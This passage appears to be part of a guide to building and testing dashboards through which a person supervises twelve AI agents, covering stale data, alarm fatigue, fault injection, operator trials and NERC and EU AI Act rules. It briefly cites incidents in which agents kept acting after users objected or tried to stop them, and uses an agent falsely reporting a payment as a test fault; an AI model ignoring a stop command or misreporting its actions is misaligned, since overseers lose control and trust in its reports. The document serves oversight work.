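Many supervisors look at the summary at the top of the page more often than at the rows below it. Suppose that at 14:10 nine agents report "healthy" and agent 8 reports "degraded". Agents 3 and 11 have sent no reports for several minutes, and the last report from each was "healthy".

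If a dashboard uses each agent's last health report, however old, it counts the two silent agents as healthy and shows "11 of 12 healthy", or 92 per cent. The correct summary is "9 healthy, 1 degraded, 2 unknown". Between nine and eleven agents are healthy, and nobody can narrow that range without contacting agents 3 and 11.

A dashboard can count silent agents as healthy even when the software has detected the silence. Gosmar and colleagues store an agent's lifecycle state, such as "online" or "unreachable", separately from its health, so an agent can be both online and degraded. This design is sensible, but a query that reads only the health field will still return eleven agents marked "healthy". The query has to check the lifecycle state first and count every unreachable agent as unknown, whatever its last health report.

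Leaving silent agents out of the calculation is no better. The page would then show nine healthy agents out of ten, or 90 per cent. If agent 8 also crashed, the figure would rise to nine out of nine, or 100 per cent. The total should therefore come from a fixed list of the agents that should be running. That list cannot be limited to agents that have registered with the server, because it would then omit any that never started.

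The two pages differ more when the failure is larger. If the store stopped accepting reports while all twelve agents were healthy, the careless page would show "12 of 12 healthy" indefinitely, but the correct page would soon show "12 unknown".

Other totals need the same treatment. "412 invoices read today" should become "At least 412 invoices read today; nothing from agent 3 since 14:02". The page can also check its summary, because the counts of healthy, degraded and unknown agents must add up to twelve. Agents that the company has switched off on purpose need their own category.

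### Announce changes of mode and fallbacks

A supervisor who does not expect a mode change will probably not look for one, so the announcement has to stay on the screen until she sees it. The Boeing 747-400 draws a box around a new mode label for ten seconds, yet the pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed changes the system had made by itself.

Such a short highlight would be even less useful on an agent dashboard. If the supervisor reads agent 7's row once every ten minutes, a ten-second highlight has about a 1.7 per cent chance (10 ÷ 600) of showing when she looks. A highlight that stays until she acknowledges it will be showing at her next reading, at most ten minutes after the change. If ten minutes is too long, the change also needs an alert.

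After she acknowledges the change, the highlight can go but the mode label should remain. The Royal Majesty's "DR" stayed on the screen for the whole voyage, so keeping the label on the screen is not enough. It also has to be large and close to something she uses. For agent 7, it should be beside the messages she is reading or on the button she would press to stop them, not on a settings page or in a corner of the screen.

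The mode label should describe what the agent will do. "Mode B" requires the supervisor to remember a definition, whereas "Agent 7 now sends messages without approval (changed 14:02 by software update)" gives the new behaviour, the time and the cause. The button can also change from "Review drafts" to "Stop sending", so that she sees the new behaviour when she reaches for the button.

Colour can support this message but should never be the only way to convey it. Roughly one man in twelve of northern European descent has difficulty telling some reds and greens apart, and a screenshot printed in black and white has no colour. A word and a symbol remain readable in both cases. Flashing attracts attention but quickly becomes a nuisance. Hill and colleagues allow it only for events that need immediate attention, and limit it to two rates between 0.8 and 5 flashes a second. The rates must differ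 by more than two flashes a second so that people can distinguish them.

The dashboard should announce a fallback even if the work continues. Suppose agent 10's usual AI model becomes unavailable and the agent switches to a smaller one. Orders still go through, so the supervisor sees nothing wrong until the smaller model makes a mistake or also fails. The NRC warns that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, and that operators may lose track of the situation before they suddenly have to act. The NRC recommends showing the loss of a backup until the backup is available again.

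The announcement should include any work the supervisor must now do. NRC describes a training exercise in which a computerised system for emergency procedures failed. The crews went back to paper successfully, but following the procedures then took three people instead of one. For agent 10, the row might read "Smaller model since 14:02: check orders above 10,000 euros yourself".

When a change gives an agent more power, the company can require the supervisor's confirmation instead of relying on a display. For example, the software can hold agent 7 in drafting mode until the supervisor confirms that it may send messages itself. This would not suit an emergency fallback, which often has to happen before anyone can respond.

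### The objection from alarm fatigue

Each of these labels and warnings takes up some of the supervisor's attention. People who receive too many alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue, so adding warnings could make the dashboard less safe.

The evidence for this effect is good. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined about 12,700 alarms that signalled irregular heart rhythms and found that 89 per cent were false. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. When a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded about a quarter of the time.

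This is reasonable behaviour, so a detector's false alarms make people less likely to respond to real ones. If one real freeze occurs in 20 days, and the detector raises ten false alarms a day as in the earlier heartbeat example, only about one alarm in 200 is real. With the longer deadline, which adds ten seconds of waiting, one in three is real. If the supervisor behaves like Bliss's participants, she is then much more likely to respond.

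Operators can also get too many true alarms. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. EEMUA 191, an industrial alarm-system guide that Fermilab's designers also consulted, treats up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset as manageable.

Stale data should stay marked. Only alarms need to be strictly limited, because an alarm interrupts whatever the supervisor is doing, while a mark stays in its row until somebody looks at the value. Hill and colleagues restrict alarms to abnormal conditions that require timely action, and want each alarm to have a defined response that the operator has time to carry out. NRC likewise advises grading alerts by how urgently someone must act and sending some to maintenance staff instead. If agent 9's delivery plan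 is 16 minutes old, one minute past its limit, a mark is enough as long as no van is about to leave. If agent 5 stops reporting while it can still make payments, the supervisor needs an alarm.

Grouping alarms by common cause prevents most alarm floods. Suppose the company's AI provider fails and stops eight agents. Each agent might trigger three alarms, one for stalled work, one for a missed deadline and one from a colleague waiting for its answer, making 24 alarms for one fault. The dashboard should instead send a single alarm, "AI provider not responding: 8 agents affected", and list the agents below it.

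Grouping alarms can hide an unrelated failure. If agent 12 loses its database connection during the provider's outage, it should get a separate alarm. The dashboard therefore needs a record of which services each agent depends on, and should group only alarms that fit the shared cause. Waiting to see which alarms belong together also delays them. A ten-second wait uses a seventh of agent 5's 70-second limit, so urgent alarms should go out at once and join the group afterwards.

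Planned work also causes needless alarms. Fermilab's guide calls for a way to suppress alarms that an experiment is expected to cause. On the agent dashboard, a suppression should name the agents it covers, stay visible on the page and end automatically, so that one set for a two-hour update does not silence agent 4's alarms for a month.

Audible alarms on a heart ward in Boston fell by 89 per cent, from about 88,000 to about 10,000 a week, after the ward removed duplicate and low-value alarms and made the remaining ones require action (Whalen and colleagues, 2014). This was a single ward, and the company would still need to review its own past alarms before deciding which ones it can safely drop.

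### When delayed data arrives all at once

The page needs particular care when a lost connection is restored. If twelve agents each report every five seconds, a ten-minute outage leaves 1,440 reports waiting. A page that displays them in order will replay the past ten minutes at high speed.

Suppose the page can process 20 reports a second. New reports keep arriving at 2.4 a second, so the backlog shrinks by 17.6 a second and takes about 82 seconds to clear. The page is behind until then, and that delay alone exceeds the limit for agent 5's payments. If the page first loads only the newest report from each agent, it has twelve reports to process and can show the current state in under a second. It can add the other reports to the history afterwards.

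Both steps should order reports by observation time. If the page keeps whichever report arrived last, an old "working" report that was stuck in a queue can overwrite a newer "failed" one. Graphs should also plot each value at its observation time and shade the period for which data was missing when the supervisor was watching. A graph based on arrival times would show a burst of activity that never happened.

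When a dashboard reconnects, it should sort old alarms before showing them to the supervisor. Suppose agent 3 stalled at 14:03 and recovered at 14:06, while agent 5 has been waiting for approval of a payment since 14:08. Only agent 5 should trigger an alarm, because it still needs her to act. Agent 3 belongs in a short summary: "While disconnected, 14:00 to 14:10: agent 3 stalled for 3 minutes and recovered". Without that summary, she would not know to check the invoice that agent 3 was reading when it stalled.

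While the "out of date" mark is showing, the page should also disable any button that depends on current data. Otherwise she might approve a payment that a colleague rejected during the break. Controls that only make things safer, such as the one that cuts off an agent's access to the payment system, should stay available.

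## Test the dashboard with injected faults and real operators

A warning is useful only if it appears when something fails and the supervisor then does the right thing. An assessor can test both by causing failures on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Cory Minton, an executive at the monitoring software company Splunk, told IT Brew that if a dashboard doesn't turn red in an exercise, it won't in production either. A dashboard that passes the exercise can still fail in production, since it may have passed by luck or because its operators knew that trouble was coming.

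### Make sure that a pass means something

The assessor works on a copy of the system with no connection to the bank, and begins with runs in which nothing is wrong. A dashboard whose monitor raises warnings in every run would pass every fault test, so the assessor has to count the warnings in these clean runs as well. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a system of AI agents on the documents of 120 invented companies, then repeated the test with errors present for 100 of them, making 220 runs. One monitor raised about 46 findings in every run, with or without errors, because part of the agent system treated every document as an invoice. Those findings made up roughly 10,000 of the study's 10,453.

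The next step is to inject a fault while the agents are busy. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) follows a sensible order: deploy the system, confirm that it is healthy, keep requests flowing, inject the fault with a tool called Chaos Mesh, and look for evidence of it in the logs. In a dashboard test, the assessor would look for that evidence on the screen. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the program that injects the faults also writes each fault's type and location to a separate record. The assessor needs such a record because the test also covers the dashboard's own log.

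Some injected faults never take effect. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on many machines, repairs some failures automatically. The test plans in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) therefore specify the state required beforehand, the target, the order of operations and a check that the fault took effect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) distinguishes dormant faults, which sit in code that the test never runs, from faults that the system absorbed. If agent 5 restarts within two seconds of a simulated crash, the missing warning is not a dashboard failure, and the assessor should repeat the trial with a longer fault.

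Someone other than the dashboard's designers should choose the faults. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a detector that caught 71 per cent of failures with 4.4 per cent false alarms, but the researchers tested it on simulated data into which they had built the patterns it looked for. They say they base no claim about real use on this result.

### The fault-injection plan

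The table gives one example of each fault. Deadlines run from the start of the fault unless the table gives another starting point. They assume the intervals used earlier for agent 5: a heartbeat every 10 seconds, a warning after 25 seconds of silence, and up to five seconds for an update to reach the screen. All the deadlines fall within the 70-second limit for cancelling a wrong payment.

| Fault | How to inject it | What must appear | Deadline |
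|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Kill agent 5's process and block its restart | "Agent 5 unreachable, last report 14:02" | 30 s |
| Freeze | Stop agent 5's main loop but let its heartbeats continue | "Agent 5 stalled", with the time of its last completed step | 60 s |
| Delay | Slow agent 5's adapter so that its reports fall further and further behind | A stale mark and the true age of the data | When the data is 70 s old |
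| Replay | Disconnect agent 5 and resend its reports from an hour ago | "Agent 5 unreachable; old reports rejected" | 30 s |
| Partial loss | Discard agent 12's error reports | "Error count incomplete: reports missing from agent 12" | 30 s |
| Wrong clock | Set agent 5's clock 40 seconds ahead | "Agent 5: clock error, age unknown" | 30 s |
| False self-report | Make agent 5 report a payment that it did not make | "Agent 5: paid. Bank: no payment" | 60 s |

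The last deadline depends on how often the company can read the bank's records. Until the company has read them, the row should show "not yet checked with the bank".

The assessor then repeats the faults at the other steps, from agent to browser. Seven faults at six steps make 42 tests, minus the few combinations that don't apply, such as a false self-report from a queue. The correct response depends on the step. A cut at the queue or the store affects every agent, so the test event sent through the whole path should cause the entire page to be marked within 50 seconds. If the link to the browser fails, the page should mark itself within 25 seconds. If the browser freezes, the test passes only if the separate program phones the supervisor within a set time, such as 60 seconds.

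The assessor should test partial loss in at least two ways. The first is to discard reports that already have a sequence number, which leaves a gap that reveals the loss. The second is to have the agent's software drop reports before numbering them, which leaves no gap. Some components may never have sent any data. *TORAI* (2026) found that 4 of the 11 services in Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop that researchers often use, have no tracing by default. To find such blind spots, the assessor should compare the page with a full list of components.

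Faults can also hide each other, so a few tests should combine two. Suppose the assessor lets agent 5's adapter fall 60 seconds behind, sets the agent's clock 40 seconds ahead, and then lets the delay grow to 90 seconds. The age shown on the page stays between zero and 70 seconds, although the data ends up 20 seconds too old. The test event doesn't reveal the delay because it doesn't pass through agent 5's adapter. Only a direct comparison of the clocks would reveal it.

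A video of the screen is the best evidence of when a warning appeared, because a server's log records only that the server sent it. The recording should continue after the fault ends, since a warning that clears before the page shows current data again is also a failure.

### Measure the dashboard and the supervisor separately

Whether the dashboard marks a fault and whether the supervisor notices it and acts correctly are separate measures. Suppose that in 40 trials the dashboard marks 36 faults on time, and the supervisor responds correctly to 18 of those and to none of the other four. The combined success rate is 45 per cent. Marking all 40 faults on time would raise it only to about 50 per cent if she still responded correctly to half of them, while responding correctly to all 36 marked faults would raise it to 90 per cent. The company should therefore work on the display or her workload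 first.

If an operator catches a fault that the dashboard did not mark, the trial still counts against the dashboard, because she may have been lucky or an odd delay in the simulation may have alerted her.

The assessor should write down the correct action before the trial, because almost any response can look reasonable afterwards. "Opens agent 5's page" is not enough if the right action is to cancel the payment. Three times are worth recording: from the fault to the mark, from the mark to the operator's first relevant action, and from that action to its effect. The assessor can compare them with the 70, 20 and 30 seconds allowed in the age limit calculation.

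The trial ends when an outside record shows that the action worked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents involving AI agents and has a separate category for cases where attempts to stop or override the agent did not restore human control. In many of these incidents, the agent continued after receiving the user's objection. If a supervisor presses "cancel" in time and the simulated bank still releases the payment, the system has failed the test even though she did her part.

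### Why operators detect more when they expect a test

A supervisor who knows that an assessor is injecting faults has good reason to investigate anything odd. Suppose that 90 per cent of stale rows look odd to her, for instance because a job seems to be taking too long, and so do 10 per cent of live rows. In a test where half the rows are stale, an odd-looking row is stale nine times out of ten. At work, where perhaps one row in a thousand is stale, the figure is

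(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

She sees the same thing in both cases, but at work about 110 of every 111 investigations would find nothing, so she stops investigating.

Experiments show the same effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial pictures of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on the same emergencies, presented either as they usually are in training or as a surprise. The pilots responded well to the emergencies presented as in training, but more slowly and less consistently to the surprises.

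An announced test gives a best case because supervisors know to look for the fault. It takes little effort and is worth running first. If supervisors miss a fault even then, no further study is needed to show the problem. Faults they notice still need an unannounced test.

The company can run such a test safely by having supervisors work on the copy routinely. Each supervisor might train there on generated orders for 20 two-hour sessions, only three of which contain faults. She agrees in advance that faults may occur, but does not know when they will occur or what they will be. She also needs other work to do during the sessions, as on an ordinary day. The company should promise not to use the results against her, or she will treat every session as an exam.

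A more realistic version feeds the copy with live data through a one-way link. The operator works from the copy, where the assessor can delay or freeze what she sees, while a colleague supervises the real agents from an unaltered page. Her commands must reach only the copy. Without this separation, the company would risk repeating NORAD's mistake of letting test data into a live system. The assessor also needs an agreed phrase that ends the test at once if a real emergency begins.

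Even the unannounced test probably slightly overstates how well she notices faults in normal work, because three faults in 40 hours is far more than the one freeze in 20 working days assumed earlier.

### Pause the simulation and ask questions

Endsley's pause-and-question method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), can reveal misunderstandings that an operator's response to a fault does not. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which brings together 14 earlier reviews, explains how to use it. After three to five practice runs, the experimenter pauses each scenario at least two or three times, at random moments three to six minutes apart and never in the first three minutes. During each pause, which lasts at most two minutes, the experimenter hides the screens and asks 10 to 15 questions.

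For the twelve agents, the questions should cover perception, understanding and what comes next:

- Which agents have sent no report in the past minute?
- Is agent 7 drafting messages or sending them?
- Does the bank confirm agent 5's last payment, or only the agent?
- If nobody acts, which agent will miss a deadline in the next ten minutes?

The correct answers must come from the simulation's record of the agents, not from the page. If agent 3 has crashed and the page still reads "working", a supervisor who answers "working" has read the page correctly but is wrong about the agent. The choices should include "impossible to tell from the page", which is a good answer once updates have stopped.

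SAGAT is good at detecting differences between designs. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley found that it detected an expected difference in about 86 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. Most of this evidence comes from her own reviews, and critics have warned that the way she selected results may overstate how well the scores predict performance.

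The link with performance is weaker. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness including SAGAT, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.26. This means the scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later analysis of 87 studies, calls the association moderate. An assessor can reasonably use SAGAT to compare two versions of a page and find out what people misunderstand, but a high score doesn't show that a supervisor will act correctly.

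Critics object that the pause disturbs the task and that the questions test memory. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists six problems with such methods, and cites evidence that people forget details within the 14 seconds they need to report them. It also points out that people rely on their displays instead of memorising what they show. In one study, scores fell as participants got richer means of communication, so a designer relying on SAGAT could have chosen the poorest means. A dashboard that reliably shows each value's age could lower scores in the same way, because the supervisor doesn't need to memorise the age.

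de Winter and colleagues then had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the participants wrote down the state of the dials. These answers were only weakly related to how many crossings a person detected, whereas the share of crossings at which the person had looked at the dial correlated with detection at 0.78. Part of that strong result is built in, since it is hard to detect a crossing without looking. Eye movements would also be a poor measure for stale data, because a supervisor can look straight at a frozen "working" and believe it.

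Evidence is mixed on whether pausing the simulation to ask questions disturbs the supervisor. Endsley found no sign of disturbance in her own experiments, described earlier, and none of the 11 studies in her later review found that the pauses harmed performance or raised workload. However, de Winter and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by McGowan and Banbury in which interruptions reduced performance. The assessor can avoid most of the problem by asking questions in some sessions and timing responses to faults in others. Otherwise, a supervisor who is asked about silent agents will look for them as soon as the simulation resumes.

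### How little a few passes prove

Suppose the dashboard marks the fault in 30 trials out of 30. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials this gives 9.5 per cent. A dashboard that misses faults at that rate would still have a 5 per cent chance of missing none in 30 trials, and one that misses one fault in 20 would have a 21 per cent chance.

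When more than 30 trials produce no failures, 3 ÷ n is a good shortcut for the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Statistics software may give a higher figure, 11.6 per cent for 30 trials, because the usual two-sided calculation provides 97.5 per cent confidence when there are no failures, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains.

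To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the assessor needs

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 trials without a miss. If one trial fails, the number rises to 473. At three minutes each, 299 automated trials of the dashboard take about 15 hours. Trials with people are far more expensive. Four supervisors who each complete the 20 sessions described above would spend 160 hours and face only 12 faults. Twelve correct responses would leave a miss rate of up to 22 per cent possible, and 299 trials would take nearly 4,000 hours.

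Small tests are much better at exposing a bad design. If supervisors miss four faults out of ten, a true miss rate of 10 per cent is hard to believe, because it would produce four or more misses only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

The formula applies only if the trials are independent. Killing the same process 30 times on an idle system is closer to one trial than to 30, so the assessor should vary the agent, the load and the moment of failure. Thirty trials with one supervisor show mainly how that supervisor behaves, and after the first few she will expect the next fault.

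If each of the seven faults is tested 30 times without a miss, each could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5 per cent. Assuming all seven are at that limit gives a 50 per cent chance of missing at least one fault in a full set, which is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. It is better to treat each full set of seven as one trial, so that 30 sets without a miss put the limit for a whole set at 9.5 per cent.

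### Studies of people overseeing AI agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced, found and fixed each error in three real X-ray experiments. In each, a human worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents. The human detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the subordinate agents' errors, but did not necessarily miss the rest, because another agent may have caught them first. The human's own errors were mostly slips, misread status and inaccurate estimates.

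Operators' confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch faults. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

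None of these studies froze, delayed or replayed the status that people were reading. An experiment from the 1990s at the Halden research centre came closer. Six of its staff handled simulated disturbances at a nuclear plant while a text list of alarms stopped updating for some periods. They answered questions during pauses modelled on SAGAT. Overall, the frozen list made little difference to their scores. The three best-qualified participants scored lower after the list started updating again, which the researchers had not expected. But a second alarm display kept working throughout, so the experiment is weak evidence about a supervisor whose only page has frozen.

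## Respond when the screen cannot be trusted, and meet the rules that apply

Even a dashboard that passes its tests will sometimes lose data or show something false. Control rooms for the North American grid have backup systems and trained crews, yet NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* cites 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019 that involved the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. That is almost eight a month, and reporting was voluntary, so there were probably more.

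Grid companies also plan for losing both their primary and backup control systems. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from NATF, a forum of transmission companies, considers how utilities could keep operating without them. NATF calls this a "spare tire" approach. A company with twelve AI agents likewise needs a reduced service that the supervisor can oversee without the dashboard.

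### Start on suspicion and warn everyone

The supervisor should start the procedure when the page marks its data as stale, or when an outside report contradicts the page and she can't quickly explain why. She should not wait for proof. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators received calls that contradicted their screens for more than an hour before they concluded that their own computers were at fault.

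She then warns everyone who relies on the page, including technicians, warehouse staff and colleagues who approve payments. She also marks the agents' status as unreliable for any program that reads it. A useful message is "Agent status unreliable since 14:02. Do not use the dashboard to approve payments or send out orders. Next update at 14:30." The "since" time should be the last moment the data was known to be right, because people may have to review any decision made after it. The message should go by phone or another channel that doesn't share the dashboard's network.

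Grid operators have a similar duty. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires them to notify their regional coordinator and affected neighbours of planned monitoring outages, and of unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more. Thirty minutes is too long for agents. If agent 5 makes 200 payments in an eight-hour day, it makes about 12 every half an hour.

### Check the agents another way

The supervisor next needs sources that do not pass through the failed part of the data path. She can check payments on the bank's website, messages in the mail server's log and deliveries by calling the warehouse. The company should keep the addresses, phone numbers and login details somewhere she can reach during a network failure. She should also practise using these sources, since AWS's staff were slow with a backup tool they rarely used.

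These checks take longer than reading a page. At two minutes per agent, checking all twelve takes 24 minutes, so she should start with the agents that can make payments or write to customers.

She may want to type what she finds into the dashboard for her colleagues. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists manual entry as one way to handle bad data, but also lists manual values that override measurements as a possible quality problem. Both apply, because a typed value may be correct at 14:10 but will not update itself. It should carry her name, the time of her observation and an expiry time.

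### Let permission to act expire

A "stop" command may never arrive if the fault that broke the monitoring also cut off the agent. A permit that expires by itself is safer. The payment system could accept agent 5's payments only with a permit that lasts 15 seconds. A small program on separate equipment would renew the permit as long as the agent's heartbeats and the test numbers sent back by the supervisor's page both keep arriving on time.

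With the warning times used earlier, the longest that agent 5 could continue is

- after its own last heartbeat: 25 + 15 = 40 seconds
- after the observation time of the last test number to reach the page: 50 + 15 = 65 seconds.

Both are within the 70-second limit for cancelling a wrong payment, but the second leaves only five seconds for network delays. If the program that renews the permits crashes, payments stop within 15 seconds.

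A monitoring fault now stops payments even if agent 5 is working perfectly. A failure spread in a similar way through Lambda's dependence on CloudWatch. The company can reasonably accept this drawback for irreversible actions, but an agent that only reads invoices should be able to work without a permit.

### Compare the cost of pausing with the cost of acting unseen

A rough estimate shows which agents to pause. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong and costs the company 4,000 euros on average unless the supervisor catches it. If agent 5 makes 25 payments an hour without supervision, the expected loss is

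25 × 4,000 ÷ 500 = 200 euros an hour

Holding those payments for an hour does almost no harm if the invoices are due in several days. A longer hold does more harm once suppliers begin to charge for late payment or stop deliveries.

For orders, however, stopping costs more than continuing unseen. The company receives 3,000 orders a month, or about 19 per working hour. If one in 300 contains an error that costs 100 euros, taking orders unseen costs about 6 euros an hour. If each order earns 40 euros, turning every customer away costs about 760 euros an hour.

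These estimates use the agents' normal error rates, which are probably too low for an outage because the fault that disabled the dashboard may also have damaged the agents' data. With ten times as many errors, the expected losses rise to 2,000 euros an hour for payments and 63 for orders. This strengthens the case for pausing payments. Taking orders still makes sense if at least one customer in ten would otherwise go elsewhere, because losing one in ten would alone cost 76 euros an hour.

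Averages also hide the rare case in which an agent repeats the same mistake many times. The company can limit the resulting loss by having the payment system enforce a maximum total for the outage.

### Stop each task at a safe point

Some tasks are unsafe to stop halfway. If agent 9 has cancelled one van but not yet booked its replacement, an immediate stop leaves the orders without transport. If agent 5 stops after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may pay again when it restarts.

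The designer should therefore mark the points where each task can safely stop. Agent 9 can stop before the cancellation or after the new booking. When a pause begins, the agent continues to the next safe point and starts nothing new. If it doesn't get there within a set time, such as two minutes, a person takes over and phones the haulier. A payment can be retried safely if it has a unique reference that the bank accepts only once.

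The table shows how the company might treat each action during an outage:

| Action | While monitoring is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Continue | Staff can check the result later |
| Take an order | Continue, but unusually large orders wait for approval | Turning customers away costs more than the likely errors |
| Pay an invoice | Wait for approval | The bank releases the money after 120 seconds |
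| Write to a customer | Save a draft and wait for approval | Nobody can recall a message the customer has read |
| Change a delivery plan | Finish any change under way, then wait for approval | A half-finished change may leave orders without a van |
| Delete records or change an agent's permissions | Blocked until monitoring works again | The supervisor could not see the effects |

A supervisor's approval is useful only if she can see reliable evidence. To approve a payment, she needs the original invoice and the bank's record, because the page's summary may be wrong. The checking agent's approval should not replace hers, since the same outage may affect the agent too.

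She also needs enough time. At two minutes each, 25 payments an hour would take 50 minutes, so she should approve only those due that day and leave the rest on hold. If agent 7 writes a message every four seconds, it produces 900 drafts an hour, so she should pause it completely.

### Restore normal work in steps

A restarted dashboard may still be wrong, as FirstEnergy's alarm program was. Before the agents return to normal, the supervisor and the technicians should confirm that the page agrees with what the agents are doing:

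1. Test events reach the page on time, and the test agent's deliberate silence produces a warning.
2. The page agrees with an outside source for each of the twelve agents.
3. The bank's list of payments matches the dashboard's, starting from the last moment when somebody knew the data was right.
4. Nobody has left a typed value, a suppressed alarm or a temporary setting in place.

The second check has to compare observation times. If the page shows agent 3 on invoice 4417 at 15:00:05 and a direct check finds it on invoice 4418 at 15:00:09, both may be correct. The fourth check would have helped MISO, where an analyst repaired the state estimator but forgot to switch its trigger back on.

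A two-hour outage leaves about 50 payments waiting. Colleagues may have made some of them by hand, so the software should compare each one with the bank's records again before releasing it. Releasing ten at a time lets the supervisor stop the rest if the first batch goes wrong. One named person should then tell everyone who received the warning that the outage is over.

A dashboard running on its backup still needs repair. The 2017 text of a NERC standard requires regional coordinators to test their redundant data links and to start restoring redundancy within two hours if a test fails. It also gives operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring tools. A person supervising AI agents should have the same authority, so that nobody updates the dashboard without her agreement.

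### What the grid standard requires

The closest binding rule to the subject of stale displays is TOP-010, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*. It applies to companies that operate transmission networks or balance supply and demand. NERC's board adopted it in 2016, 13 years after the blackout that helped to prompt it. Each company must have

- criteria for judging the quality of its real-time data
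- a way to show that quality to its operators
- steps for resolving problems with whoever supplies the data, when poor quality affects its analysis
- a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails.

Transmission operators must also judge and display the quality of their analysis, such as the results of a state estimator.

The last item in the list addresses the 2003 failure at FirstEnergy, where operators got no warning that their alarm program had stalled. NERC suggests a heartbeat monitor and says a stalled alarm processor must not disable it. The monitor may run inside the same system, because NERC removed the word "independent" from an earlier draft. A monitor inside the same system could have warned FirstEnergy's operators soon after 14:14, when only the alarm program had stalled, but it might have failed with the server at 14:41.

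The standard sets no maximum age for data and no deadline for the notification. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) shows that a draft of the companion standard for regional coordinators required a criterion for readings "not updated within a predetermined time period". The final version dropped that requirement, and NERC's guidance now gives the criterion as an example of what the criteria may include. Leaving the maximum age open is sensible because the right limit depends on the decision, but a company could meet the standard with a limit that is too long for some of its decisions.

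The current US version appears to be TOP-010-1(i). The suffix comes from NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* (2016), which changed how seriously NERC rates some violations but did not change operators' duties. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists the standards due to take effect in the coming years for companies in Texas and includes no replacement for TOP-010.

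### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets oversight and logging rules for high-risk AI systems. It classes systems as high-risk mostly by their use, and the uses it covers include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). Agents that take orders and read invoices probably fall outside this class. Agent 9 could qualify if it assigned routes to drivers based on their past behaviour, because the Act's list includes systems that allocate work on that basis.

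The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay does not cover the transparency duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people. Agents that talk to customers may therefore already be subject to some rules.

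Three articles matter most for a dashboard:

| Article | What it requires for a high-risk system | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, on logs | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Whether to record what the supervisor's screen showed |
| 14, on human oversight | People can oversee the system effectively, detect malfunctions, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state | How old the displayed data may be, and how to show that monitoring has failed |
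| 26, on deployers (organisations that use the system) | The deployer follows the provider's instructions, assigns competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitors it, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Whether to pause the system when monitoring fails but there is no other sign of danger |

A page that presents an hour-old "working" status as current would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because the supervisor could not detect a malfunction from it. This is an interpretation, since the article mentions neither data age nor heartbeats. Article 14 also calls for measures that help people remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning in the training material would be a weak way to do this if the page hid the age of its data.

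Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing the dashboard may meet that test if the agents make decisions about people and nobody can check those decisions, but it does not meet it automatically.

If the provider's instructions included "Stop automatic decisions when status data is more than 70 seconds old", the deployer would have to comply. A company that develops a high-risk system and uses it under its own name is also its provider, so it has to meet Articles 12 and 14 and write the instructions itself.

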